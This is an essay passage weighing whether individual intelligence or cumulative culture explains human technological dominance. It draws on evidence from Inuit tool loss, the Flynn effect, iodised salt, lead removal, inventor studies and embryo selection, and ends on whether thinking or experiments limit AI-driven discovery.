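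Some archaeologists and philosophers think the evidence doesn't support this model. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarises the critique by Krist Vaesen and three colleagues, who argue that the Tasmanian record conflicts with the model's predictions and that no data show population size directly affecting the rate of innovation. Henrich and others replied that the critics had ignored studies that found such a link. Laboratory experiments give the model some support, since larger or partly connected groups tend to build up more knowledge, according to the review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*. But archaeologists can't easily tell whether people stopped making a tool because they forgot how or because they no longer needed it.

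The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case, because they clearly needed what they lost. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their belongings. This left the group without kayaks, bows or fishing spears. The survivors had normal human brains and remembered that these things existed, but for 40 years they couldn't work out how to make them, and their numbers fell. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the missing tools, which the Polar Inuit adopted immediately, and their population grew.

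The economist Michael Kremer applied the idea to whole continents in 1993. He assumed that each person has a fixed chance of inventing something each year and that everyone can then use the invention. If the chance is one in a million, 4,000 people produce one invention every 250 years, while 400 million produce 400 every year. Better technology can also feed more people, who then invent more.

Kremer checked this against regions that the rising seas had separated. By about 1500, the joined lands of Europe, Asia and Africa had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland, had died out. This order exactly matches the order of the regions' sizes, which would happen by chance one time in 120 (5! = 120). But larger regions also have more kinds of plants and animals that people can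 domesticate, so population may not explain the whole pattern. A large population isn't enough by itself, or China would have industrialised before Britain.

This evidence concerns the number of people in a population and how well they are connected. It suggests that the intelligence behind technology belongs largely to groups, which supporters of the intelligence-first view can accept if they count a population's combined brain power as intelligence. The evidence doesn't compare more able people with less able ones, so it doesn't show that ability is unimportant.

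### A step that can happen only once

Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the rise of humans is a poor precedent for smarter machines. In his view, two things separate people from chimpanzees today: a language for abstract ideas and the ability to improve the technology they inherit. Chimpanzees have neither, so each was a step from zero to one that cannot be repeated. For example, physicists can already predict the motions of the planets very accurately, so a more intelligent being could improve those predictions only slightly.

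Vinding also quotes Hanson's reply to the claim that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson argues that goldfish don't understand us because they seem unable to think abstractly about anything, while people can think abstractly and already have sciences that apply to minds more capable than their own. This is a good answer to the strong version of Vinge's event horizon, which says that nobody can foresee anything about a world with smarter minds.

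It is less convincing as a limit on what such minds could do. The Wright brothers' first powered flight was a step from zero to one, and it lasted 12 seconds. Aviation changed society through later improvements, which were all differences of degree. Vinding himself says the human leap unfolded gradually over thousands of years, so most of its effects also came after the first step.

Apes may also have some cumulative culture. In a 2024 experiment at a Zambian sanctuary, 66 chimpanzees had access to a peanut machine for three months, and none worked out how to use it. After researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned from them. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes most of the abilities behind human culture as the upper end of a range that includes other species. If so, a difference of degree was enough to make humans dominant, and another might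 be enough to displace them. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman proposed instead in 2024 that other animals accumulate culture too, but that only human culture is open-ended, with no apparent limit to what it can add. That would support Vinding's argument, since a machine couldn't be more open-ended than humans already are.

### Why apes never took it

Those who put intelligence first answer the cultural account by arguing that apes lack cumulative culture because their brains can't support it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to use a spoon and respond to spoken instructions, but she never said a word. Chimpanzees' throats are badly suited to speech, but later apes who learned signs instead did not develop anything like a full grammar. By contrast, deaf children in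 Nicaragua, who met in new schools from the late 1970s, created their own sign language. Pinker cites research on them to show that people can develop a language without an established community to teach it.

Human culture does need a human brain, but that doesn't show which feature of the brain matters. Neanderthals' brains were at least as large as ours, yet they never spread as widely, so size can't be the whole explanation. The important change may have been a talent for language or imitation, as Herrmann's results suggest, more than a general improvement in reasoning.

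Brains and culture probably also shaped each other. Pinker, in *The cognitive niche*, points out that know-how, language and cooperation each make the other two more valuable. For instance, language makes knowledge more useful because people can trade what they know. *The origins of human cumulative culture* treats advanced mental abilities as a result of natural selection for passing on culture. But living in a group need not always lead to better brains. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, note that group living creates new uncertainties for an animal but can also remove others, which reduces the animal's need for cognition. If brains and culture shaped each other, it makes little sense to ask what share of human dominance is due to brains.

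### Is a 700-point gap small?

Vinding uses chess to question another common picture of intelligence, in which chimpanzees score 60, a village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, while future machines score hundreds more. Chess players have Elo ratings, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A beginner may be rated 300, and Magnus Carlsen's record is 2882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated about 3600. On those figures, Carlsen at his peak was more than 2,500 points above a beginner and only about 700 below a perfect player.

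The Elo formula gives the weaker player's expected score when the gap is 700:

1 / (1 + 10^(700/400)) ≈ 0.0175

A win counts as one point and a draw as half, so Carlsen could expect 1.75 points from 100 games, perhaps from three or four draws. (Vinding gives a figure of around 1.5%.)

That is a small gap compared with the human range, as Vinding says, and it is also an overwhelming one. Suppose that the two played ten games, that none could end in a draw, and that the weaker player had a 1.75% chance in each. The chance of winning at least six would be about

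210 × 0.0175⁶ ≈ 0.000000006

or six in a billion. A player in the "expert" class faces roughly similar odds against Carlsen, and nobody considers such players his rivals. If we want to know how wide the range of human skill is, we should look at the points. If we want to know who would win a conflict, we should look at the odds.

Chess is a doubtful model for either purpose. It probably ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so beyond some level players gain nothing from more skill. The estimate of that level is shaky, since some rating lists already put the best programs above 3600, although ratings from games between programs aren't strictly comparable with human ones. Engineering has no known ceiling of this kind above human ability. Chess players also can't invent new pieces, whereas people did roughly that when they made spears and guns to use against other animals.

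Chess exaggerates the value of skill in other ways too. Both players start with equal forces, but a grandmaster with an extra queen and plenty of time will usually beat the best program, and people would control the power stations at the start of any contest with machines. One player's gain in chess is also always the other's loss. A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* said that most real interactions aren't like that, and gave the example of chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who has visibly committed to going straight will beat a rational opponent, who has to swerve.

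### A machine that inherits the library

A language model starts with much of what people have written, unlike an ape or a human baby. It can also pass on what it learns by copying itself. The larger-brain and shared-culture accounts give different reasons to expect a lot from such a machine.

On Pinker's account, how well the machine reasons matters most. If it reasons better than people, it should solve problems that have defeated everyone who had the same books. On the cultural account, learning from the books gives it a huge advantage, but only once, because people have no second body of writing to give it. One participant in the same discussion doubted that anyone could have done much with a modern language model in 1950, even with the right code and computers, because there was no internet to train it on.

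After that, the machine would have to add to the library, and on the cultural account its progress would depend on how many minds were contributing and how well they shared results. Vinding infers that a single machine is unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else, since human power grew through exchange among many people. But his argument applies much less to a large population of machines, which one company could own because programs can be copied in minutes. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's account of the past is therefore compatible with very rapid progress in the future.

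Perfect copying would also protect machines from losing skills as the Polar Inuit did. In Henrich's model, it makes α zero, so no skill is ever lost. But it also makes β zero, so no skill improves either, because the model's improvements come from copies that differ from the original. Machines would need another source of variety, such as their own experiments, and a million copies that all make the same guess may learn little more than one would.

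Written knowledge also has gaps. The many books Franklin's men had didn't contain what the Netsilik knew about seals, and the techniques Zeiss's employees use to make mirrors may not be in any book. Even good instructions can fail when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that people often need to know why a technique works before they can adapt it to new materials or a new environment. A machine that had only learned to repeat successful methods would have the same trouble, but one that understood causes could work out a substitute.

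To help separate the two accounts, researchers could give one strong model and a large team of weaker ones the same library, computing budget and unsolved problem. If reasoning matters most, the strong model should usually win. If accumulation matters more, the team should win, as long as its members try different things and can build on one another's results.

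## What has happened when people became more intelligent

In the twentieth century, scores on intelligence tests rose so fast that an average young adult in 1990 would have outscored most people of their grandparents' generation. Inherited ability can't change much in two generations, but food, health and schooling all affect mental ability. If rising intelligence transforms societies, this rise should have had visible effects.

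### Thirty points in a century

Psychologists call the rise in IQ scores the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. Others had mostly missed it because test publishers regularly used a new sample of people to reset the average score to 100. Flynn looked at people who had taken both an old and a new version of the same test. They usually scored higher on the old one, which compared them with an earlier generation.

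Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million people in total. Overall scores rose by 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013:

0.28 × 104 ≈ 29 points

Wikipedia's *Flynn effect* quotes the psychologist Ulric Neisser as saying that, by the standards of the 1990s, American children in 1932 had an average IQ of about 80, and nearly a quarter of them would have seemed mentally deficient. Flynn wrote in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* that either today's children are far brighter than their parents, or IQ tests are sometimes poor measures of intelligence.

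The gains were uneven. Scores for reasoning about unfamiliar problems rose about twice as fast as scores for vocabulary and other acquired knowledge. On the main test for children, according to EBSCO's *Flynn effect*, scores rose sharply on questions about what two things have in common but much less in arithmetic. Flynn's favourite example was a question about what dogs and rabbits have in common. The answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals, but he thought a child in 1900 would have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That child was not stupid, but had less practice at sorting things into abstract categories, which modern schools and jobs constantly require.

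Some psychologists conclude that the gains in IQ scores are "hollow", meaning that they don't reflect a rise in general ability. People who do well on one kind of test question tend to do well on others, and researchers summarise this pattern with a statistical factor called *g*, for general ability. If people had simply become more intelligent, scores should have risen most on the questions most closely tied to *g*. *To g or Not to g?* (Giangrande, Womack and colleagues, 2026) tested this with data from 1,187 children from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took tests between 1957 and 1999. Children born a decade later had overall IQs about three points higher. But on eight of the test's eleven parts, the gain was larger or smaller than the part's tie to *g* would predict. Scores rose less than expected on vocabulary, for instance, and more than expected on putting pictures in order to tell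 a story.

Giangrande and colleagues still reject the word "hollow". They point out that *g* is a statistic, and that the damage from a head injury doesn't match it exactly either, yet nobody calls that damage unreal. This is a good reply, because if people got better at abstract reasoning, they gained part of what "intelligence" means here, whether or not *g* rose. But they didn't necessarily gain 30 points' worth of every ability. An average person in 1910 and one in 2010 probably differed much less than two people today who score 70 and 100.

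The rise in IQ scores has slowed since the 1980s. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) lists Denmark, Finland and the Netherlands among the countries where scores have levelled off or fallen. In Norway, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg found in 2018 that younger brothers had begun to score lower than their older brothers. This makes a genetic explanation for the decline unlikely and suggests that whatever raised scores can stop working.

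### The missing renaissance

Flynn looked for the social effects in a 1987 paper, which reported that young Dutch men had gained about 20 IQ points in 30 years. If all scores had risen equally, almost 60 times as many people were now above 150 by the old standard. He wrote that the result should have been "a cultural renaissance too great to be overlooked". He searched newspapers for mention of one and found none, and the number of Dutch patents had fallen since the 1960s.

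The sixtyfold figure may be too high, since Wikipedia cites a comparison in which the gains came mostly in the lower half of the range. But Jonathan Wai and Martha Putallaz found that scores also rose among the top 5% of American students, so if the scores reflect real gains in intelligence, the shortage of extra geniuses is still unexplained.

Economic growth didn't speed up either. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year since the late nineteenth century. There have been booms and slumps but no lasting acceleration, and productivity grew more slowly after 1973 than in the 25 years before.

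This is weaker evidence against the intelligence-first view than it looks, because a steady rise in ability might add a steady amount to growth. Studies of individuals suggest that one more IQ point goes with wages about 1% higher. If that holds for the whole workforce, the Flynn effect would have added

0.3 points a year × 1% = 0.3% a year

which is about a seventh of American growth. Nobody could pick that out of the national accounts by eye. To make growth accelerate, smarter people would have to speed up discovery itself, as Bostrom supposed they would when he imagined his 1% drug. Perhaps they did, and discoveries became harder to make at the same time. So the Flynn effect counts heavily against the idea that two or three decades of rising scores will transform a society, and lightly against the idea that ability contributes to growth.

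### Iodine in the salt

The Flynn effect probably has many causes, and most of them, such as schooling, would change society even if they did not raise intelligence. A cleaner test of how intelligence affects society would use something that raises intelligence and does little else.

The introduction of iodised salt in the United States comes close to being an example. The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which control how a baby's brain develops before birth. In the early twentieth century, many Americans far from the sea got too little iodine, especially around the Great Lakes. The most common sign was goitre, a swollen thyroid gland in the neck. In May 1924, grocers in Michigan began selling salt with added iodine. The Morton Salt Company was selling it nationwide within months, and by 1930 iodised salt outsold plain salt eight to one.

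Feyrer, Politi and Weil (2017), in *The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency*, compared men born just before and just after the change, in places with a lot of goitre and places with little. They didn't have the men's test scores. But in the Second World War the army sent recruits with high scores to its air force more often, so they could infer ability from where each man served. They estimated that iodine raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the population. Averaged over everyone, that is

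0.25 × 15 ≈ 3.8 points

or roughly a decade of the Flynn effect. (The change also had victims. Deaths from thyroid disease rose among older people whose bodies had adapted to too little iodine.)

*When It Rains It Pours* (Adhvaryu, Bednar and colleagues, 2018) followed the same generation through the censuses of 1950 to 1980, comparing people born in 1920–23 with people born in 1928–31. Both groups could eat iodised salt as children, but only the younger group benefited from it before birth. The younger group's income rose by 11% more in states with high goitre rates than in states with low rates.

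That average includes people with no earnings, and most of the gain came from women who took jobs. Among people who were working, income rose by only about 1%, for men and women alike. Schooling rose by about two weeks. Women also married about three months later, to husbands with more education and higher incomes.

Army records suggest that men's ability rose a lot, but they benefited little from it. Adhvaryu and colleagues think the effects differed between the sexes because nearly all men already worked and most women did not. They attribute about 6% of the rise in women's paid employment between 1950 and 1990 to iodised salt. Women's move into paid work was a large social change, and greater intelligence helped to bring it about. But its contribution was small, and the effect on whether these women worked had faded by their forties and fifties. The researchers estimate that the extra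 work was worth nearly $2 billion a year in 2016 dollars, less than a thousandth of the American economy in 1950.

### Lead in the petrol

Lead harms young children's brains, so removing it should make people more intelligent. Sweden cut the permitted amount of lead in petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. In *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling followed 800,000 children who grew up during the change. They estimated each neighbourhood's lead levels from moss, which has no roots and takes up lead only from the air, and compared children born in the same neighbourhood at different times.

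Children who breathed in less lead did better at school and were less likely to have a criminal conviction by age 25. The effect was stronger for boys. Halving the lead in a child's blood from 10 to 5 micrograms per decilitre raised the chance of finishing high school by 10% and lowered the chance of a conviction for property crime by 3 percentage points. Below about 3 to 5 micrograms, further reductions made much less difference.

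Better reasoning doesn't seem to be the explanation. When the boys grew up, most of them took the tests for military service, which measured reasoning and included an interview with a psychologist. Their perseverance and emotional stability were consistently related to lead, but their reasoning scores were not. An earlier draft, *The Long-term Effects of Early Childhood Lead Exposure* (Nilsson, 2009), reported a gain in cognitive ability, but that finding disappeared in revision. The 2017 version also found little effect on earnings at ages 29 to 40. The published version, *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), puts the possible earnings gain at 4%.

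Swedish children had fairly little lead in their blood to begin with. The link with IQ is clearer at higher levels, as in a long-running study of more than 1,000 people described in Popular Science's *The devastating effects of childhood lead exposure could last a lifetime*. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimated that lead cost Americans born between 1966 and 1970 an average of 5.9 IQ points. It calculated the loss from blood lead levels, without testing anyone. If the estimate is right, people who had lost an average of almost six points were turning 30 in the late 1990s, when American productivity was growing faster than it had for decades. Productivity might have grown even faster without the lead, but the loss didn't prevent a boom.

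### Do countries with higher scores grow faster?

The effect seems larger when whole countries are compared. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann's *Do Better Schools Lead to More Growth?* (2012) compared the economic growth of 50 countries between 1960 and 2000 with their pupils' results in international mathematics and science tests. A country that scored one standard deviation higher (100 points on the tests' scale) grew about 2 percentage points faster each year. After 40 years, a country growing at 4% a year would be more than twice as rich as if it had grown at 2%. Among countries with similar test scores, the number of years that children spent at school made little difference to growth.

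Growth may also raise test scores. Hanushek and Woessmann tried to rule this out by comparing immigrants in the United States. Immigrants schooled in high-scoring countries earned more than those schooled in low-scoring countries. Immigrants from the same countries who had gone to American schools showed no such pattern. This is good evidence that schools teach something employers value, but weaker evidence about national growth. In 2017, Hikaru Komatsu and Jeremy Rappleye found that test scores predicted growth much less well when growth was measured over the years after the tests.

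In *Intelligence, Human Capital, and Economic Growth* (2006), Garett Jones and W. Joel Schneider ran 1,330 regressions of economic growth on national IQ, controlling for different sets of other factors. IQ was statistically significant in 99.8% of them. Each additional IQ point was associated with annual growth that was 0.11 percentage points faster.

The national IQ data are weak. They came from the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen, whose 2002 book had test results for only 81 of its 185 countries and estimated the rest from neighbouring ones. Their figure for Equatorial Guinea came from children in a home for the developmentally disabled in Spain. When Jelte Wicherts and two colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010, they put the average IQ at about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. The worst samples tend to come from the poorest countries,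 so we can't assume that the errors make the relationship look weaker than it is, as random errors usually would. Running 1,330 regressions on the same figures doesn't correct these errors.

The Flynn effect provides another check. American scores rose by about 20 points between the 1930s and the 1990s. If each point added 0.11 percentage points to growth, the economy should have been growing faster by

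20 × 0.11 = 2.2 percentage points a year

by the end, or about twice as fast as before. It wasn't. Jones and Schneider could answer that ability helps poor countries to catch up by adopting technology that already exists, while the leading country has nobody to copy. That is plausible, and it would make intelligence valuable largely because it helps people use other people's inventions.

Jones thinks a country's average IQ matters more than a person's own because intelligent people save more, cooperate better and choose better policies, which benefits everyone in the country. But national averages can't rule out that wealth raises IQ scores, and the division of Korea shows how much income can vary for reasons other than ability.

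### Who becomes an inventor

Even if average ability matters little, large changes might depend on a few exceptional people. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman picked about 1,500 Californian children with very high IQs and followed them into adulthood. Most did well. None won a Nobel Prize, but two boys he had tested and rejected, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later did.

Modern studies use harder tests and predict achievement better. *Who Rises to the Top?* (Kell, Lubinski and Benbow, 2013) followed 320 Americans whose mathematical or verbal reasoning before the age of 13 put them in the top 1 in 10,000. By 38, about 44% had a doctorate or a professional degree in law or medicine, compared with around 2% of the general population. Related studies found that, within the top 1%, those with the highest scores went on to produce more patents and scientific papers. There is no sign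 of a point beyond which extra ability stops helping scientists.

But clever children often have clever, well-off parents, so some of this may be due to their upbringing. In *The Social Origins of Inventors* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Ufuk Akcigit and colleagues matched Finnish patents with the tests that young men take for military service. Men with higher scores were more likely to become inventors, even compared with their own brothers. Sons of richer fathers were also more likely to become inventors, but the difference was much smaller once the researchers accounted for the father's education and the son's score. High ability increased a man's chances of becoming an inventor by more if his father was richer.

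Opportunity seems to matter more in the United States. *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, 2019) used tax and patent records for 1.2 million inventors. Children of the richest 1% of parents were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from the poorer half of families. In New York City, where the researchers also had school records, differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap. Even among children with top scores, those with rich parents were much more likely to become inventors than those with poor parents.

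Growing up around inventors helps to explain the rest. Among adults living in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley are especially likely to patent computer technology, while those who grew up in Minneapolis, which has many makers of medical devices, tend to patent medical devices. Inborn ability is unlikely to be that specific. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular field if they grew up near women who had invented in it, but growing up near male inventors made no difference. Bell and colleagues calculated that if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented as often as white men from the richest fifth of families, the United States would have four times as many inventors.

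The best attempt to hold ability constant uses the International Mathematical Olympiad, where teenagers from around the world attempt the same six problems. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaulé (2020) traced what contestants from 1981 to 2000 did later. Each extra point on the 42-point test was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. A gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from one of the top ten departments. However, contestants from low-income countries published 34% less and received 56% fewer citations than contestants from rich countries with the same score.

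Olympiad scores partly reflect coaching. If anything, this strengthens the point about opportunity, because a teenager from a poor country who ties with one from a rich country has probably had less help. The loss may be greater in laboratory sciences, since mathematics needs almost no equipment.

These studies are consistent with each other if ability and opportunity multiply each other's effects. Neither would then account for a fixed share of the result. A society would gain a lot from making its children more talented if it already finds and trains its best minds, but little if its talented children never meet a scientist.

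There is a similar pattern among high earners, though income is a poorer guide to who changes society. *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (Marc Keuschnigg, Arnout van de Rijt and Thijs Bol, 2023) compared the wages and military test scores of about 59,000 Swedish men. Average ability rose with pay up to around €60,000 a year and then levelled off, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than those just below them.

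This doesn't prove that ability stops raising earnings. The test put men into nine groups, and the highest contained everyone in the top 4%, so it couldn't distinguish a very able man from a genius. Luck would also produce a similar plateau. If a few men make fortunes by being in the right firm at the right time, the highest earners will be a mixture of the brilliant and the lucky, even if ability helps at every level. The study is better evidence that the people with the most money aren't necessarily the cleverest.

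### Choosing embryos, and other ways to raise ability

School is still the most reliable way to raise intelligence. In 2018, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education raises IQ by 1 to 5 points. Stimulant drugs are less effective than their reputation suggests. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 volunteers three common "smart drugs" and a hard packing puzzle. On the drugs, the volunteers tried harder but got worse results. Brain implants let some paralysed people control a computer, but nobody has shown that implants improve a healthy person's reasoning.

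Transhumanists expect more from genetics. People undergoing IVF often have several embryos and can choose which to implant. Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated what would happen if they chose the one with the best genes for intelligence. They assumed that the genetic differences a test could detect among one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points. The gain is then 7.5 multiplied by how far the best embryo is likely to be above the average one:

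| Embryos to choose from | Lead of the best, in standard deviations | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Selecting from 100 embryos instead of 10 adds only about seven IQ points. Shulman and Bostrom thought repeated selection could achieve far more, and estimated that ten rounds might add as much as 130 points. In each round, scientists would grow eggs and sperm from the best embryo's stem cells, use them to make new embryos and select again, without waiting for anyone to grow up. Biologists have bred mice from eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, but no human child has been born this way.

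Real genetic tests are much weaker than the table assumes. Ehud Karavani, Or Zuk and colleagues calculated in 2019 that choosing among ten embryos would gain about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. They also found that in 28 large families with adult children, the child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in only seven.

Companies now sell this kind of selection anyway. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, offered to test 100 embryos for up to $50,000 and promised a gain of more than six IQ points. By 2025 two more American companies were selling embryo tests that included intelligence, Nucleus Genomics for about $6,000 and Herasight for up to $50,000. Genetic scores have improved since 2019, so gains of several points may be possible for couples with many embryos, but most couples have only a few. The children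 born from selected embryos are still too young for anyone to check the predictions.

Even if the tests work, few people will use them soon. IVF accounts for 2% to 3% of American births. If all those parents selected embryos and their children each gained three IQ points, the average for all children born that year would rise by less than a tenth of a point. The Flynn effect raised average scores by more than that every four months. A child conceived in 2027 would also be unlikely to finish a PhD before the 2050s.

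Selection could matter more for the number of people with very high scores. On the usual bell curve, raising a group's average by three points nearly doubles the share of its members who score above 145. If discoveries depend on such people, a small gain in the average might have a noticeable effect, as Shulman and Bostrom pointed out. But the gains in the Dutch data should have produced a much larger increase in exceptional people, and Flynn couldn't find it. Bell and colleagues' estimate also suggests that a country could get far more new inventors by giving people who already have the talent a chance to invent.

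### Minds beyond the human range

People who think intelligence is the main driver can reply that all this evidence comes from within the human range. A gain of 30 IQ points may be tiny on a scale that includes apes and future machines. A biologist who compared clever chimpanzees with dull ones might find that the clever ones got more nuts, but would have no reason to predict from this that a much more intelligent species would build cities.

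The argument is right that studies of iodized salt can't measure the effect of a superhuman mind. But it also means that transhumanists can't cite the rise of humans in support of modest enhancement, since children whose parents chose the best of ten embryos would still be well within the human range. That precedent could only apply to something like ten rounds of selection.

The human evidence is also of some use in predicting what smarter machines would do. The olympiad contestants' later work improved with ability up to the top of the scale, which gives some reason to expect a still better mathematician to discover more. Contestants from countries with few good universities did much less. A machine wouldn't need 25 years to mature, and it would probably be less limited by its surroundings, since a company that had spent billions of dollars building it would have every reason to give it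 the best library, computers and colleagues available.

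## Whether thinking or experiment limits discovery

Human cells in a dish take about a day to divide, and a cleverer biologist can't speed them up. If scientists spend most of their time waiting for processes like this, a machine that thinks a thousand times faster won't make a thousand times as many discoveries. Mathematicians, by contrast, are mostly held up by a lack of ideas. Greater intelligence may therefore help much more in some fields than in others, and AI's results in 2026 allow a first comparison.

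In 2008, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, made the best-known case for the importance of experiments in *Thinkism*, a post on his blog The Technium. He imagined that a smarter-than-human AI appears on 12 February 2045, Ray Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and predicted that "not much" would happen the next day. He called the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism", and he accused singularitarians of confusing intelligence with work.

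Kelly argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every existing paper and thinking hard, because the papers don't contain enough data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. A simulated cell can run faster than a real one, but scientists still have to check the simulation against real cells.

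Kelly agreed that a superhuman AI would speed up science and denied only that the results would be instant. In a later post, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he called IQ overrated in science because persistent or imaginative people often succeed where the smartest fail. This claim is harder to accept, at least for mathematics, where olympiad contestants with higher scores later published more.

### The arithmetic of waiting

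A short calculation shows how much waiting matters. Suppose that a project takes one year, that thinking takes up a share p of it, and that experiments take up the rest, 1 − p. If thinking becomes s times faster, it takes p/s of a year, while the experiments take as long as before. The whole project is then faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If thinking takes 80% of the time and becomes 100 times faster, the result is

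1 / (0.2 + 0.008) ≈ 4.8

If thinking takes 80% of the project's time and experiments take 20%, even infinitely fast thinking could make the project at most five times as fast. If thinking takes only half the time, the limit is twice as fast.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much extra processors can speed up a program. The law applies whichever part of science is slow. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine, such as running tests and analysing data, and that AI can speed this up enormously. The other 10% is insight, where each step depends on the one before. Science could then go at most ten times faster, and thinking would be the limit. But a faster mind could also get through a series of insights faster, if it didn't have to wait for an experiment between them.

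### Ten experiments instead of a thousand

The formula leaves out one of the main benefits of better thinking, which is that scientists may need fewer experiments. Suppose that one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium. A scientist who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. A cleverer scientist mixes half of them together and tests the mixture, which shows which half contains the right one, and then divides that half again. If the compounds don't interfere with one another, ten tests are enough, because

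2¹⁰ = 1,024

With no other information, even a superintelligence couldn't guarantee an answer in fewer than ten tests, since each has only two possible results.

If better thinking also cuts the time spent on experiments to a tenth, the earlier project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.02 + 0.008) ≈ 36

instead of 4.8. This possibility is central to *Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, which suggests that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments to learn what a lesser one would learn from a thousand. It adds that scientists could also run experiments faster, on smaller samples and many at a time. One machine it describes tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each. With that machine, the search for the right compound takes a single round, and the scientist doesn't need the clever trick with mixtures. Here better technology does the work of better thinking.

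*Think Twice* argues that a lack of ideas can limit discovery, and cites inventions that came surprisingly late. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans could have made hot-air balloons, but the first known flight was in 1783. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, but nobody saw a cell until the seventeenth century. The balloon is the better example, because a good microscope also needs clear glass and accurate grinding.

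*Think Twice* also argues that minds can learn a lot from very little data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon from a picture of only 42 pixels. But they had already seen portraits of him, and nobody who hadn't could have worked out his face from those pixels. Kelly argues that biologists don't yet have this kind of prior data about ageing.

For some experiments, none of these shortcuts work. A reader discussing *Think Twice* on LessWrong pointed out that there is no Moore's law for particle accelerators, and expected the slowest parts of civilisation to hold back the rest.

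### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024), a former biologist and the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He rejected both the idea that it would transform the world in days and the idea that it would add very little.

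Amodei borrowed from economics the question of how much an increase in one input helps when the others stay the same. An air force short of planes gains little from more pilots. In the same way, extra intelligence adds little where data are scarce, where cells and machines work at their own speed, or where laws and habits stand in the way. Some systems are too chaotic to predict far ahead, and nobody can break the laws of physics. Over time, though, he expects greater intelligence to help people get around many of these limits, for example through a test on cells that replaces a test on animals.

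He guessed that AI would produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that more than half of biology's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique for measuring or altering living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that the discoveries depend more on skill than luck. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

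CRISPR supports Amodei's argument less clearly than it seems to. For years after CRISPR was discovered, biologists didn't know what it was for, and they needed experiments to show that it protects bacteria from viruses and how it cuts DNA. A cleverer biologist might have run those experiments earlier but could not have skipped them. The researchers who make repeated discoveries may also have the best laboratories, so intelligence may not be the only reason for their success. Still, Amodei makes a point that Kelly neglected. If the discoveries that matter most are new tools for experiments, intelligence can shorten the time that experiments take.

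Amodei didn't predict a hundredfold speed-up, because some experiments must follow others and a century of progress in one year would require too many things to work the first time. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* shows that biologists are far from being able to count on first-time success. They can't reliably predict whether a gene from a common plant will produce a working protein in a bacterium.

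Others find Amodei too cautious. One participant in the online discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* doubted that anyone could be confident that most of his bottlenecks are unavoidable. Another thought human-like robots could speed up experiments at least tenfold. *The (R)evolution of Scientific Workflows in the Agentic AI Era* (2025) describes a potential hundredfold acceleration if AI agents run automated laboratories. It mainly aims to cut the delays while people analyse data, plan the next step or book equipment. Robots can remove those delays, but not the time that biological processes take, such as the day cells need to divide.

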